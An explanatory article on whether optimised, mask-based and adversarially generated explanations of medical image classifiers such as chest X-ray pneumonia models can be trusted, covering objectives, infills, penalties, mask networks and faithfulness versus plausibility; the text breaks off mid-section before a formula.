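# Can optimised and adversarial explanations of medical image classifiers be trusted?

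## What these explanations show and what trusting one means

A medical image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray and returns a number for each diagnosis it has learned. It gives no reasons for the number, so researchers have built explanation methods that add a picture of the image regions behind it. Some of these methods find the picture by optimisation. A second program repeatedly alters the image, measures how much the classifier's number changes, and selects a small alteration that changes it a lot. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to give their users enough information to interpret an output, but does not prescribe a technique for doing so. Hospitals in Europe may therefore encounter any of these methods.

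Suppose a classifier returns a score of 0.91 for pneumonia on a patient's chest X-ray, and the screen shows a red patch over the lower part of the right lung. The patch could mean that the score falls when a program paints out this part of the lung. It could also mean that the score stays high when everything except this part is removed. A radiologist may see a white opacity there and assume that the patch marks the infection. Or the program may have found a pattern of changes to which the classifier is oversensitive, and the patch's neat outline may come from a setting that forbids ragged ones. The patch looks the same in each case, so a reader cannot tell from its appearance alone which one is true.

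### From score to mask

The 0.91 is the classifier score, the number (usually a probability) that the classifier assigns to a diagnosis for an image. At an unfamiliar hospital, the score may be a poor guide to whether the patient has the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital, and each model's probabilities fitted the other hospital's patients badly. A cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no, and cut-offs chosen at one hospital also work badly at another. When Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, moved one of their classifiers from the NIH to Stanford, it detected 0.8% of oedema cases instead of 42.4%,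 although it still ranked patients with oedema above the others fairly well. An optimised explanation accounts for the score, or for a change in it, and is calculated without using the patient's true diagnosis.

A mask assigns each pixel a value from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. The red patch is a mask shown in colour, and red can mark either high or low values. Fong and Vedaldi developed the approach on everyday photographs in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They looked for regions to delete, so their masks have low values where the evidence lies, and they subtract the mask from 1 before displaying it.

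When the program removes part of an image, it has to fill the gap. This infill can be a constant, noise, a blur or generated tissue. Fong and Vedaldi used the first three, but none of them looks like healthy lung, and the classifier's training images did not include chest X-rays with a grey disc in them. Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, therefore trained a network on healthy mammograms to fill holes with tissue that fits the surroundings. To check the infill, they measured how well the classifier still told scans with a mass from healthy ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.89 on untouched scans, 0.88 after they filled holes in healthy tissue and 0.83 after they filled holes in the masses. The score should drop when the masses are filled, and it did, though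 not by much. More recently, *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise step by step), trained only on normal mammograms, that paints healthy tissue over marked lesions. It is meant to supply extra training images, but the same filling could be used in an explanation.

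A deletion objective selects the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, while a preservation objective selects the smallest region that is enough to keep the score. The two can mark different tissue in the same patient. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs and either opacity alone is enough to hold the score at 0.91, a deletion mask has to cover both, because the score stays up while one of them remains. A preservation mask needs only one and leaves the other lung unmarked. A clinician who took the unmarked lung for a clear lung would be wrong, even though the method had worked as designed.

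The region may contain a shortcut instead of diseased tissue. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues found one in the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Tokens differed between hospitals, and so did the frequency of pneumonia, which was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. A model that ranked the pooled cases by hospital alone, without using the images, therefore scored 0.861 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. If a classifier had learned this shortcut, a deletion mask that covered the token would be a correct explanation.

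Some methods show a second image instead of a mask. A counterfactual image is a realistic version of the patient's image that the classifier would label differently. For an enlarged heart, it would ideally show the same chest with a heart of normal size. *Mediffusion* (2024) describes a model that makes such images by adding noise to an X-ray, then removing it while guiding the result towards the opposite label. This lowered a separate classifier's score for an enlarged heart from 0.82 to 0.26. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier changes its answer. In the pneumonia case, a radiologist would see the same opacity as before, but the score would drop from 0.91 to 0.05.

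### Two senses of "adversarial"

In work on explanation methods, "adversarial" can describe either a search or a way of training. In a search, a program looks for a change to one image that changes the classifier's label, and it runs a new search for each image. In training, developers train a generator, a network that outputs images, on thousands of X-rays until it can convert a new X-ray, in a single pass, into a version that the classifier labels differently. *Combining Similarity and Adversarial Learning to Generate Visual Explanation* (2020) trains two such generators for a pneumonia classifier. One makes an "adversarial" image that the classifier should label differently from the original, and the other makes a "similar" image that it should label the same. The difference between the two generated images is the explanation.

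The case for training is partly speed. A search needs many steps per patient, and it can also overfit, so that the map picks up features of the one picture that have nothing to do with the classifier's behaviour. Mask methods divide along the same line. Major and colleagues ran 100 optimisation steps for every mammogram; in a follow-up from the same group, Lenis, Major and colleagues (2020), in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, had a network deliver the salient regions in one pass. (A third usage causes confusion. In a "generative adversarial network" the adversaries are two networks that compete during training, one making images and the other trying to spot the fakes. The diagnostic classifier need not take part.)

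Searching and training are both mathematically close to attacking the classifier. An attacker and someone seeking a counterfactual both want the image closest to the original that the classifier labels differently. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) concludes that the two problems are formally equivalent. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) makes the weaker claim that they are similar, with limits on distance to keep the change small.

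Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two are not equivalent, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be labelled correctly. He imagines a classifier that is never wrong, which would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Applied to pneumonia, the search could still find the nearest X-ray that such a classifier labels healthy, but only by clearing the opacity.

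This seems right, but it is awkward to apply in a hospital. To sort an altered X-ray into one class or the other, somebody has to decide what it truly shows, and a generated X-ray has no patient to examine. Freiesleben allows that some inputs have no true label. He also explains why, with images, the search so often ends in an adversarial example. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values to adjust, and the training images cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. A small change that flips the classifier's answer will probably produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such images.

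Wiping out the whole image would satisfy a deletion objective but explain nothing, so developers add a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number of marked pixels. A few hundred scattered pixels might then satisfy the objective, as in an adversarial attack. A total-variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, discourages this scatter and favours smooth, connected regions. Fong and Vedaldi added smoothing of this kind because their plain deletion masks tended to trigger artefacts of the network. However, the penalties also make the result harder to interpret, because they push a patch towards a compact, smooth shape even where the evidence is diffuse. The edge of the red patch is partly a product of the method, and a clinician should not take it for the edge of the disease.

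Many heatmaps in radiology come from methods that need no optimisation for each image. A gradient map records how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, and one backward pass through the network computes all the values. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network, where each feature map is a coarse grid showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place. It weights each feature map by its average gradient for the diagnosis, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) lists uses of such maps from heart disease on chest X-rays to breast masses on mammograms. Neither method removes anything from the image, so neither needs an infill or a penalty on the size of the region, but neither shows what happens to the score when the marked region is removed.

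### What a reader may be trusting

Someone who says "I trust this mask" may mean any of three things. The first is that the region affects the score, which concerns faithfulness, or how far an explanation reflects what the classifier used for its output. The second is that the disease is in that region, which concerns plausibility, or how far the explanation agrees with what a human expert expects. The third is that the patient has pneumonia. That depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the mask adds nothing to that directly.

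Plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy each need different evidence. Comparing the mask with a radiologist's outline is enough to test plausibility. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical systems, does this with the overlap score (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. This comparison doesn't involve the classifier. Testing faithfulness requires changing the region and checking how the classifier's score responds, and testing accuracy requires an independent diagnosis. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language software, warns against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, and suggests that the worst case may be an explanation that convinces people without reflecting the model. The measurements that follow come mostly from gradient maps and Grad-CAM, so the percentages may not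 apply to optimised masks, although the distinctions do.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, give an example of explanations that are faithful to the classifier but medically implausible. Their heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the side markers on chest X-rays, so they swapped the markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. Adding a marker in the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size changed the output significantly less. The markers therefore affected the score, and heatmaps that highlighted them were faithful. But no radiologist would look for COVID-19 in a side marker, and putting a positive-style marker on a negative patient's X-ray pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer.

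Plausible explanations are easy to produce. A program that outlined the lower lobes on every X-ray, without consulting the classifier, would often give explanations that look sensible. Real methods can have a similar problem. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) points out that a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something elsewhere, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists image structure and preprocessing among the reasons a heatmap may overlap a lesion even when the classifier doesn't rely on it.

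In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) made a model's heatmaps more plausible, with no clear sign that the maps had become more faithful. They trained a brain tumour classifier with an extra objective that rewards heatmaps for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The peak of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27% without the extra objective. But when they removed or restored pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them, one test favoured the new model, another favoured the old one and a third showed no difference.

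Plausible maps also accompany wrong diagnoses. Depending on the hospital and model, between 47% and 66% of the findings that Chapagai and colleagues' two classifiers flagged were false alarms. For one of the classifiers, the Grad-CAM maps were about as concentrated on the chest when the flag was wrong as when it was right. When used to tell right flags from wrong ones, that concentration scored 0.484 at the training hospital, while chance would score 0.5. It scored higher at two hospitals in Hanoi, at 0.618, but the classifier's own confidence scored 0.685 there.

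In the tumour study, too, accurate classification did not guarantee a plausible explanation. Both models classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the peak of the heatmap fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of those cases. It is hard to tell whether the heatmaps were faithful, because the score fell quickly when Akter and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels but recovered poorly when they restored those pixels first. Earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone chose to include. The models may therefore have relied on a shortcut, but the peaks could also miss the tumour because the heatmaps failed to show what the models used.

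An explanation can be both faithful and plausible, and the diagnosis can still be wrong. Zech and colleagues note that a diagnosis of pneumonia requires a fitting history and clinical picture as well as findings on a chest X-ray. The red patch may sit exactly on a real opacity, and that opacity may have produced the score of 0.91, but the patient's lung may be white for a reason other than pneumonia.

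## How a mask is computed from a classification term and penalties

The red patch in the pneumonia example is the solution to a minimisation problem. To set up the problem, somebody chose deletion or preservation, picked an infill, wrote an objective (a formula that gives every possible mask a score) and supplied a starting mask. An optimiser then adjusted the mask in small steps to lower the score, and the software enlarged the final mask and applied a threshold. A different choice at any of these stages can produce a different patch from the same X-ray and classifier.

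In the formulas below, *x* is the X-ray, *m* is the mask and *m*(*u*) is its value at pixel *u*. Φ(*x*; *m*) is the X-ray with infill wherever the mask is low, and *f* is the classifier score for pneumonia.

### Deletion or preservation

Fong and Vedaldi write the deletion objective as

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u \big(1-m(u)\big) + f\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

and the preservation objective as

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_u m(u) - f\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

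In the first formula, 1 − *m*(*u*) is the share of pixel *u* that the mask removes, so the sum measures how much of the image is removed. The second term is the score that remains after masking. The regularisation weight λ sets the threshold for removing another pixel, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than λ. In the preservation formula, each pixel that the mask keeps must raise the score by more than λ.

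If a classifier added up one contribution per pixel, and the infill contributed nothing, the deletion and preservation objectives would select the same pixels. They differ when pixels can replace each other, as in the patient with pneumonia in both lungs, where the deletion mask was larger. They also differ when the classifier needs pixels in combination. If it needs both opacities, removing one lowers the score, but a preservation mask has to keep both. Comparing the two masks can therefore show whether pixels replace each other or are needed together, which neither mask shows alone.

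*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a preservation mask and a deletion mask for a photograph of seals. The preservation mask kept a small area with part of a face and whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise a seal in it, yet the classifier classified it as a seal with more than 90% confidence. The deletion mask was much larger because it had to remove all the evidence for seals. A preservation mask on an X-ray may likewise show a fragment that is enough for the classifier but that no radiologist would call a finding.

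Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, judged by eye that deletion gave better maps than preservation. They reasoned that an image always contains some evidence to remove, whereas a preservation mask may be unable to raise an already low score without introducing artefacts. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, got their best results on everyday photographs by using both objectives at once. But they chose the best version by how well the masks located the object, which tests plausibility, so the result does not show which objective gives the more faithful mask.

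### The infill

With a constant infill, each pixel becomes *m*(*u*) · *x*(*u*) + (1 − *m*(*u*)) · μ, where μ is an average colour. A mask value of 0.5 gives an even mixture of the two. With noise, a random value for each pixel takes the place of μ. The third option in Fong and Vedaldi's paper is a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. (Anyone who reimplements the method should know that the printed formula makes the blur widen with *m*(*u*), which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps. To agree with the other two infills, it has to widen with 1 − *m*(*u*).)

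Every infill puts something new into the picture. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which can suggest grass and so raise the score for giraffes. On an X-ray, where air is dark, a black patch in the lung might also raise the score for a collapsed lung. Blur adds less new evidence, but Dabkowski and Gal warn that it leaves much of the original evidence in place when a picture consists mainly of coarse structure, such as a seashore. A hazy opacity across half a lung is also coarse, so blurring it may hardly lower the score, and a deletion mask could then miss it and mark something with finer detail.

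A more realistic infill doesn't guarantee a better mask. Phang and colleagues trained networks to produce masks for a fixed classifier of everyday photographs, and measured how often a box around the marked region failed to match the object. The error was 36.1% when they set removed pixels to zero, 36.2% when they blurred them, and 39.4% and 39.6% when they used two networks that paint in new content. This comparison is weak evidence about mammograms, where Major and colleagues had other reasons for filling the holes with generated tissue.

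### Fong and Vedaldi's objective, term by term

The full objective of 2017 adds smoothing and small shifts to the deletion formula:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1-m(u)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f\big(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);M)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the sparsity penalty, now with its own weight λ₁. Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values, one for each block of 8 × 8 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. In this formula *u* therefore runs over 784 blocks, and each fully removed block adds λ₁ to the term.

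The second term is the total-variation penalty. The symbol ∇*m*(*u*) stands for the differences between a mask value and its horizontal and vertical neighbours. The formula adds up the sizes of these differences, each raised to the power β. A uniform mask has a penalty of zero, while a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring blocks adds λ₂, whatever the value of β.

The exponent β matters when the mask fades from 0 to 1 in several steps. With *n* equal steps, each difference is 1/*n*, so the edge adds a penalty of λ₂ × *n* × (1/*n*)^β. If β is 1, a gradual edge adds the same penalty as a sudden one. If β is 2, an edge in four steps adds a quarter as much, and if β is 3, it adds a sixteenth. Developers use all three values and call the penalty "total variation" in each case. *SSplain* (2025), a method for retinal images of premature babies, uses 1 and also replaces the sparsity penalty with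 a hard limit. Dabkowski and Gal use 2, and Fong and Vedaldi use 3. An auditor therefore needs to know the exponent to tell whether a method that "uses total variation" favours soft edges.

The third term is the classification term. *M* is the enlarged coarse mask, τ is a small random shift of the image, and 𝔼 is the average over such shifts. By default, the image moves by 0 to 3 pixels while the mask stays fixed, so a mask gets a low loss only if it still works when slightly misaligned with the pixels underneath.

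The other defaults are λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, λ₂ = 10⁻², β = 3, a blur infill and 300 iterations. Fong and Vedaldi chose them for GoogLeNet, a classifier of everyday photographs. Removing all 784 blocks adds a sparsity penalty of only 0.078. If that lowered the pneumonia score from 0.91 to almost zero, the drop would far outweigh the penalty, so the penalty is far too weak to preserve much of the score. Its main effect is to favour the smaller of two masks that both suppress the score.

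Edges carry a much larger penalty than area. A hard-edged square of 10 × 10 blocks adds a penalty of 0.01 for its area and 0.40 for its outline. If three rings of blocks around the same square fade out in quarter steps, the area penalty rises to 0.017, but the outline penalty drops to 0.033. The soft fade around a patch made with these settings therefore largely results from β = 3 and is not evidence that the opacity thins out there.

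Each term prevents a particular failure. Without the classification term, the mask that minimises the objective leaves the picture untouched, because both penalties are then zero. Without the sparsity penalty, the optimiser can remove the whole picture, because a uniform mask incurs no total-variation penalty. Without the total-variation penalty, the mask tends to break up. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which trains a network to make small masks that preserve the classifier's behaviour, reports that an area penalty alone often leaves scattered speckles. Without the random shifts, a mask can depend on the exact alignment between its pattern and the pixels.

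The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) counts it as a drawback that someone has to choose the weights that balance these aims. The weights also don't carry over between masks of different sizes. When Fong and Vedaldi masked a late layer of another network, AlexNet, on a 6 × 6 grid, they used a λ₁ one hundred times as large as the default and a λ₂ one tenth as large. A weight's meaning also depends on whether the penalty is a sum or an average. Fong and Vedaldi add up the mask values, so their λ₁ of 0.0001 on 784 blocks is equivalent to a weight of 0.078 on the average. Dabkowski and Gal define their area penalty as an average and give it a weight of 0.001. Taken literally, marking the entire image would add a penalty of only 0.001, which could hardly keep a mask small, so their software may have scaled the term differently.

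### A four-pixel example

Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row, which add 0.50, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.02 to the score, for a total of 0.87. The infill adds nothing, λ₁ is 0.1, and for now every mask value is either 0 or 1. Without smoothing, a mask's loss is the remaining score plus 0.1 for each deleted pixel. Smoothing with λ₂ = 0.04 adds 0.04 for each boundary between a deleted pixel and a kept one.

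| Deleted pixels | Remaining score | Sparsity cost | Total without smoothing | Jumps | Total with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.07 | 0.20 | **0.27** | 3 | 0.39 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1 | **0.36** |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

Without smoothing, the best mask deletes pixels 1 and 3, the only two that add more than 0.1 to the classifier's score. With smoothing, the best mask also deletes pixel 2, although the classifier is the same and pixel 2 still adds only 0.05. Deleting it avoids the two extra jumps that a gap between pixels 1 and 3 would create. On an X-ray, a strip of normal lung between two opacities could end up in the red patch for the same reason.

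Real masks can also take values between 0 and 1. With β = 3 and the same weights, the mask that minimises the objective is about (0, 0.46, 0, 0.82), which gives a value of 0.34. Subtracting this mask from 1 for display, as Fong and Vedaldi do, gives pixel 2 a strength of 0.54 and pixel 4 a strength of 0.18. The reader then sees pixels 1, 2 and 3 if the software marks everything above 0.5, but only pixels 1 and 3 if the threshold is 0.6.

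### From the starting mask to the finished picture

The best mask for four pixels is easy to find by hand, but with 784 blocks and a neural network, the optimiser has to start from an initial mask and lower the objective step by step. Fong and Vedaldi tried starting from random values and from uniform masks, but did best with a disc in the centre of the image. They tested radii in steps of 5 pixels and took the smallest disc that lowered the score by at least 99% as much as blurring the entire image would. If no disc managed this, they started with the whole image blurred.

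A central disc suits everyday photographs, which often have one large object in the middle. The middle of a chest X-ray contains the heart and spine, and an opacity near the edge of a lung may lie within only the larger discs. This matters because the search does not always reach the best mask. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that direct optimisation often gets stuck in local optima, which are masks that no small change improves, although a better mask exists. Its remedy, I-GOS, lowers the score for several versions of the image at once, each a different mixture of the original and a baseline picture.

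A later version, iGOS++, helped find a shortcut in a classifier that detected COVID-19 on X-rays. Its high-resolution masks led the developers to printed characters on the images, and they confirmed that the classifier could label some patients as having COVID-19 from a printed character alone. Grad-CAM's coarser maps had highlighted only the general chest area.

At each step, the optimiser calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each mask value on the loss. It then moves all the values a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The method therefore needs a classifier that lets the software calculate gradients. A hospital that can only send images to a sealed product and read the scores cannot run the search in this form, so the term "black box" in the titles of these papers is slightly misleading. The optimisation also occasionally fails to converge. Fong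 and Vedaldi describe such a failure on a photograph of a holster that even a person would find hard to make out, and they also saw some instability with preservation masks.

After the last step, the software enlarges the 28 × 28 mask eightfold and smooths it with another blur. If a 224-pixel image covers 35 cm of chest, each pixel of the original mask becomes a block 1.25 cm wide before that blur. A mask this coarse can't trace a thin line such as the edge of a collapsed lung, even if the classifier uses that line precisely.

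The last step is to choose a threshold, which no theory determines. For comparisons with object outlines, Fong and Vedaldi tried a range of thresholds and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of images. Dabkowski and Gal used 0.5. Cutting a soft mask at a threshold also produces a mask that the optimiser never tested. To test such masks, Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks further, cut them at various levels and applied them to 5,000 photographs. The score still fell quickly as the deleted region grew. This happened with constant and noise infills as well as the blur used to make the masks, which suggests that the masks were not merely adapted to one infill.

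### Forcing the mask to choose between 0 and 1

Some later methods avoid the problem of thresholds by penalising in-between values during the search. Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, add this binarising term to Fong and Vedaldi's objective:

$$\lambda_3 \sum_u |1-m(u)|\,m(u)$$

It is zero when a mask value is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when the value is 0.5. EXP-CAM uses |*m* − *m*²|, which is the same expression written differently.

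If this term is strong from the start, it can fix a block at 0 or 1 before the optimisation has determined whether the block contains any evidence. Godi and colleagues therefore ran 300 iterations with λ₃ = 0 to get a rough mask, then another 150 with λ₃ = 2. For the second phase they also raised λ₂ from 0.0001 to 1, which smoothed the mask much more heavily.

They tested the result on 18 classes of everyday photographs. The soft masks lowered the classifier's score by 99.74% on average. When the soft masks were thresholded to the same size as the new binarised masks, they lowered it by 97.70%, compared with 99.96% for the binarised masks. The differences are small, but favour optimising the mask in the form people will see.

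However, a crisp mask is not necessarily more faithful. In the four-pixel example, a strong binarising term added to the mask (0, 0.46, 0, 0.82) would push pixel 2 down to 0 and pixel 4 up to 1. The finished mask would delete pixels 1, 2 and 3 completely and lose the 0.46 that marked pixel 2 as a borderline case. A clinician who sees a crisp outline cannot tell a block that carried most of the score from one that fell just on the wrong side of 0.5.

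### Masks from a trained network

Instead of searching afresh for every patient, Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to predict the mask. Their objective, in the notation used here, is

$$\lambda_1\,TV(m) + \lambda_2\,AV(m) - \log f\big(\Phi(x;m)\big) + \lambda_3\, f\big(\Phi(x;1-m)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

*TV* is the total-variation penalty and *AV* is the average mask value. The third term is a preservation term, which is low when the classifier still recognises the object in the region the mask keeps. The fourth is a deletion term, which inverts the mask to remove that region. The exponent λ₄ is set to 0.3, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.25 and 0.0001 into 0.06, so the objective still rewards lowering a score that is already close to zero.

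During training, the optimiser adjusts the network's weights over 250,000 photographs, instead of the values of one mask. The trained network then produces a mask for a new image in a single pass, at a rate of more than a hundred masks per second, whereas the search normally takes more than a hundred iterations per mask. Dabkowski and Gal varied the infill at random to stop the network from adapting to any one infill. They used a strong blur half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise.

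They argue that training also reduces overfitting, so there is less need for heavy smoothing to keep artefacts out. A network has to find patterns that work across many images, which makes masks full of artefacts harder to learn, though still possible in theory. For GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around their masks missed the object in 36.9% of photographs, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a box placed in the centre of every photograph.

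However, the patterns that work across many images may come from the dataset rather than the classifier. For example, Dabkowski and Gal's network takes the name of a class as an input, so that it can explain "cat" and "desk" separately in the same photograph. When they always supplied the correct class in training, the network learned to ignore this input and mark whatever object was dominant. It learned to use the class only when they supplied a wrong one 30% of the time and penalised any marking in those cases. Similarly, if most pneumonia in a chest X-ray dataset is in the lower lobes, a network could learn to mark the lower lobes even for a patient whose classifier score came from the top of the lung.

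Dabkowski and Gal concede that a mask network may have biases of its own, and their results do not rule this out. They trained a separate mask network for each of three classifiers, and the masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar. These two classifiers may use the same regions, but the similarity could also arise because both mask networks learned from the same photographs and began with the same ready-made image-processing layers, which were kept fixed. A further experiment on tiny photographs showed that a mask network can work without such layers, but that network still learned from one dataset. One safeguard is to apply the predicted mask to the patient's X-ray and run the classifier again, which takes very little computation and shows whether this mask changes the score.

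The mask network may not need much data. Phang and colleagues trained one with ten examples per class, and its localisation error rose by only 0.7 percentage points. Their network takes as input the classifier's internal activations, which already contain much of the information about where things are. They also compared training a mask network against one fixed classifier with training it against a changing collection of classifiers that kept learning from masked images. Using the changing collection reduced the localisation error from 35.7% to 33.4%. But this method trains the network to find every region that some classifier might use, and they point out that it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. A hospital checking a single pneumonia classifier could therefore get masks that localise better but include regions its classifier does not use.

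Medical versions keep the same basic idea. Lenis and colleagues applied their one-pass method to mammograms and chest X-rays. In *NEMt*, Møller, Amiri and colleagues (2025) add a mask network to an existing classifier of lung radiographs or skin images. An earlier version ignored the labels, so it could not explain one particular finding on an X-ray with several possible ones. The new version steers the mask towards a chosen label and includes a smoothing step to reduce artefacts. They report that it is several hundred times faster than the methods they compared it with, and that it scores better on measures that include complexity and sparseness. A small, simple mask can score well on complexity and sparseness even if the classifier relied on something else.

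*Relevance maps* (Rajapaksa and Khalvati, 2022) explains a classifier that distinguishes high-grade from low-grade brain tumours on three-dimensional MRI scans. A separate algorithm first divides each scan into regions of similar neighbouring tissue, starting from about 100. A network then learns to alter a region so that the classifier's output changes as much as possible, and the size of the change becomes the region's relevance. Because the regions are already defined, the method needs neither a sparsity nor a total-variation penalty, but it can't draw a boundary that the first algorithm missed. The training objective contains only the change in the output, so it doesn't penalise unrealistic tissue. The network learned from just 443 regions in six scans, three for each grade of tumour, which is little data for explaining other patients' scans.

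Training can also go wrong if the classifier learns together with the mask network. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that the mask can then encode the diagnosis. For example, a mask network that receives the whole X-ray could detect pneumonia and keep a patch in the top left corner, but keep one in the top right corner for healthy patients. A classifier trained alongside it could learn to infer the diagnosis from the position of the patch. It would be accurate and would use only the pixels that the mask kept, yet those pixels would contain no sign of the disease. Jethani and colleagues propose training the classifier to make predictions from any subset of the image, so that the choice of subset can't serve as a code.

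### Spatial attention noise masking

The same approach is still used in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026), which trains a mask network and a classifier together. The classifier makes one prediction from the masked image and another from the full one. The infill is random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the image. The objective is an equally weighted sum of five terms. Two reward correct classification of the masked and the full image, and a third keeps the classifier's internal representations of the two similar. The last two are a sparsity loss and a total-variation loss with exponent 2.

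Their sparsity loss compares the distribution of mask values with a target distribution that has most of its values near 0 or 1 and an average of 0.29. This single term serves as both the sparsity penalty and the binarising term. They argue against the plain sum of mask values used in the four-pixel example because slightly dimming the whole image can lower that sum without selecting anything.

Formby and colleagues also removed the terms one at a time, on small everyday photographs. Without the sparsity loss, the masks became almost uniformly white and kept the entire picture. They also restored pixels in the order given by the mask and measured how quickly the classifier's score recovered. This measure fell from 61.1 to 27.4 without the sparsity loss, but only to 58.9 without the smoothness loss, although the masks were then visibly noisier. Accuracy was slightly higher without the smoothness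 loss (67.3% against 67.2% on masked images, and 74.6% against 73.8% on full ones), even though they write that smoothing improves classification.

On medical images, the classifier lost little accuracy when given only the masked version. It classified 71.2% of lung CT images correctly, against 72.0% for an ordinary classifier, and 86.0% of brain MRI images, against 88.2%. Formby and colleagues conclude that the kept regions are sufficient for the prediction, but note that the masks do not show everything that contributed to it. However, their mask network receives the whole image before it selects regions, and it is trained together with the classifier, an arrangement Jethani and colleagues warn about. Training the classifier on full images as well may make a hidden code less likely but doesn't rule one out, so the kept regions may be sufficient partly because the classifier has learned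 to decode these masks.

Much of an abdominal ultrasound image is black background, so the network could satisfy the sparsity loss by removing it, without choosing between different tissues. Many of the masks kept the central part of the scan. Formby and colleagues say that the target may need adjusting for each task, and that their penalties suit distinct objects better than textures or diffuse patterns.

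## Explanations made from adversarially generated images

With a mask, someone has to choose in advance what replaces the removed tissue. A generator instead learns this from examples. Given the X-ray with a pneumonia score of 0.91, it returns a complete second X-ray that looks almost the same but scores, say, 0.05. Something in the difference between the two images changed the score. In *Combining Similarity and Adversarial Learning to Generate Visual Explanation*, Charachon and colleagues show that using the whole difference as the explanation, which they call the naive approach, works badly, and they add a second generator to fix it.

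### The naive difference

Call the generator *g*ₐ and the classifier *f*. Training looks for the generator that changes the X-rays in the training set as little as possible on average, provided that the classifier labels each result differently from the original:

$$\min_{g_a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[d(x,\,g_a(x))\big] \quad \text{subject to a changed label}, \qquad E(x) = |x - g_a(x)|$$

Here *d* is a distance between two images, 𝔼 is the average over the training set, and *E* is the map the clinician sees.

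A generator rebuilds the entire picture and never does so perfectly. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a rib has a brightness of 0.60 and a pixel in the opacity has 0.70, and the generator returns 0.55 and 0.62. The naive map shows 0.05 at the rib and 0.08 in the opacity, so the rib looks more than half as important as the opacity. But a generator trained only to copy X-rays might have returned 0.55 and 0.69. The whole difference at the rib would then be reconstruction error, as would 0.01 of the difference in the opacity. The map does not separate this error from the change that moved the score.

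### A second generator to cancel the error

The remedy is to compare the adversarial image with the output of the "similar" generator, *g*ₛ, which keeps the classifier's answer the same:

$$E(x) = |g_s(x) - g_a(x)|$$

If both generators draw the rib at 0.55, it disappears from the map. If one draws it at 0.55 and the other at 0.58, it stays. Much of the training objective therefore serves to make the two generators err in the same way. With *x*ₛ and *x*ₐ for the two generated images, and leaving out the weights on individual terms, the four losses amount to

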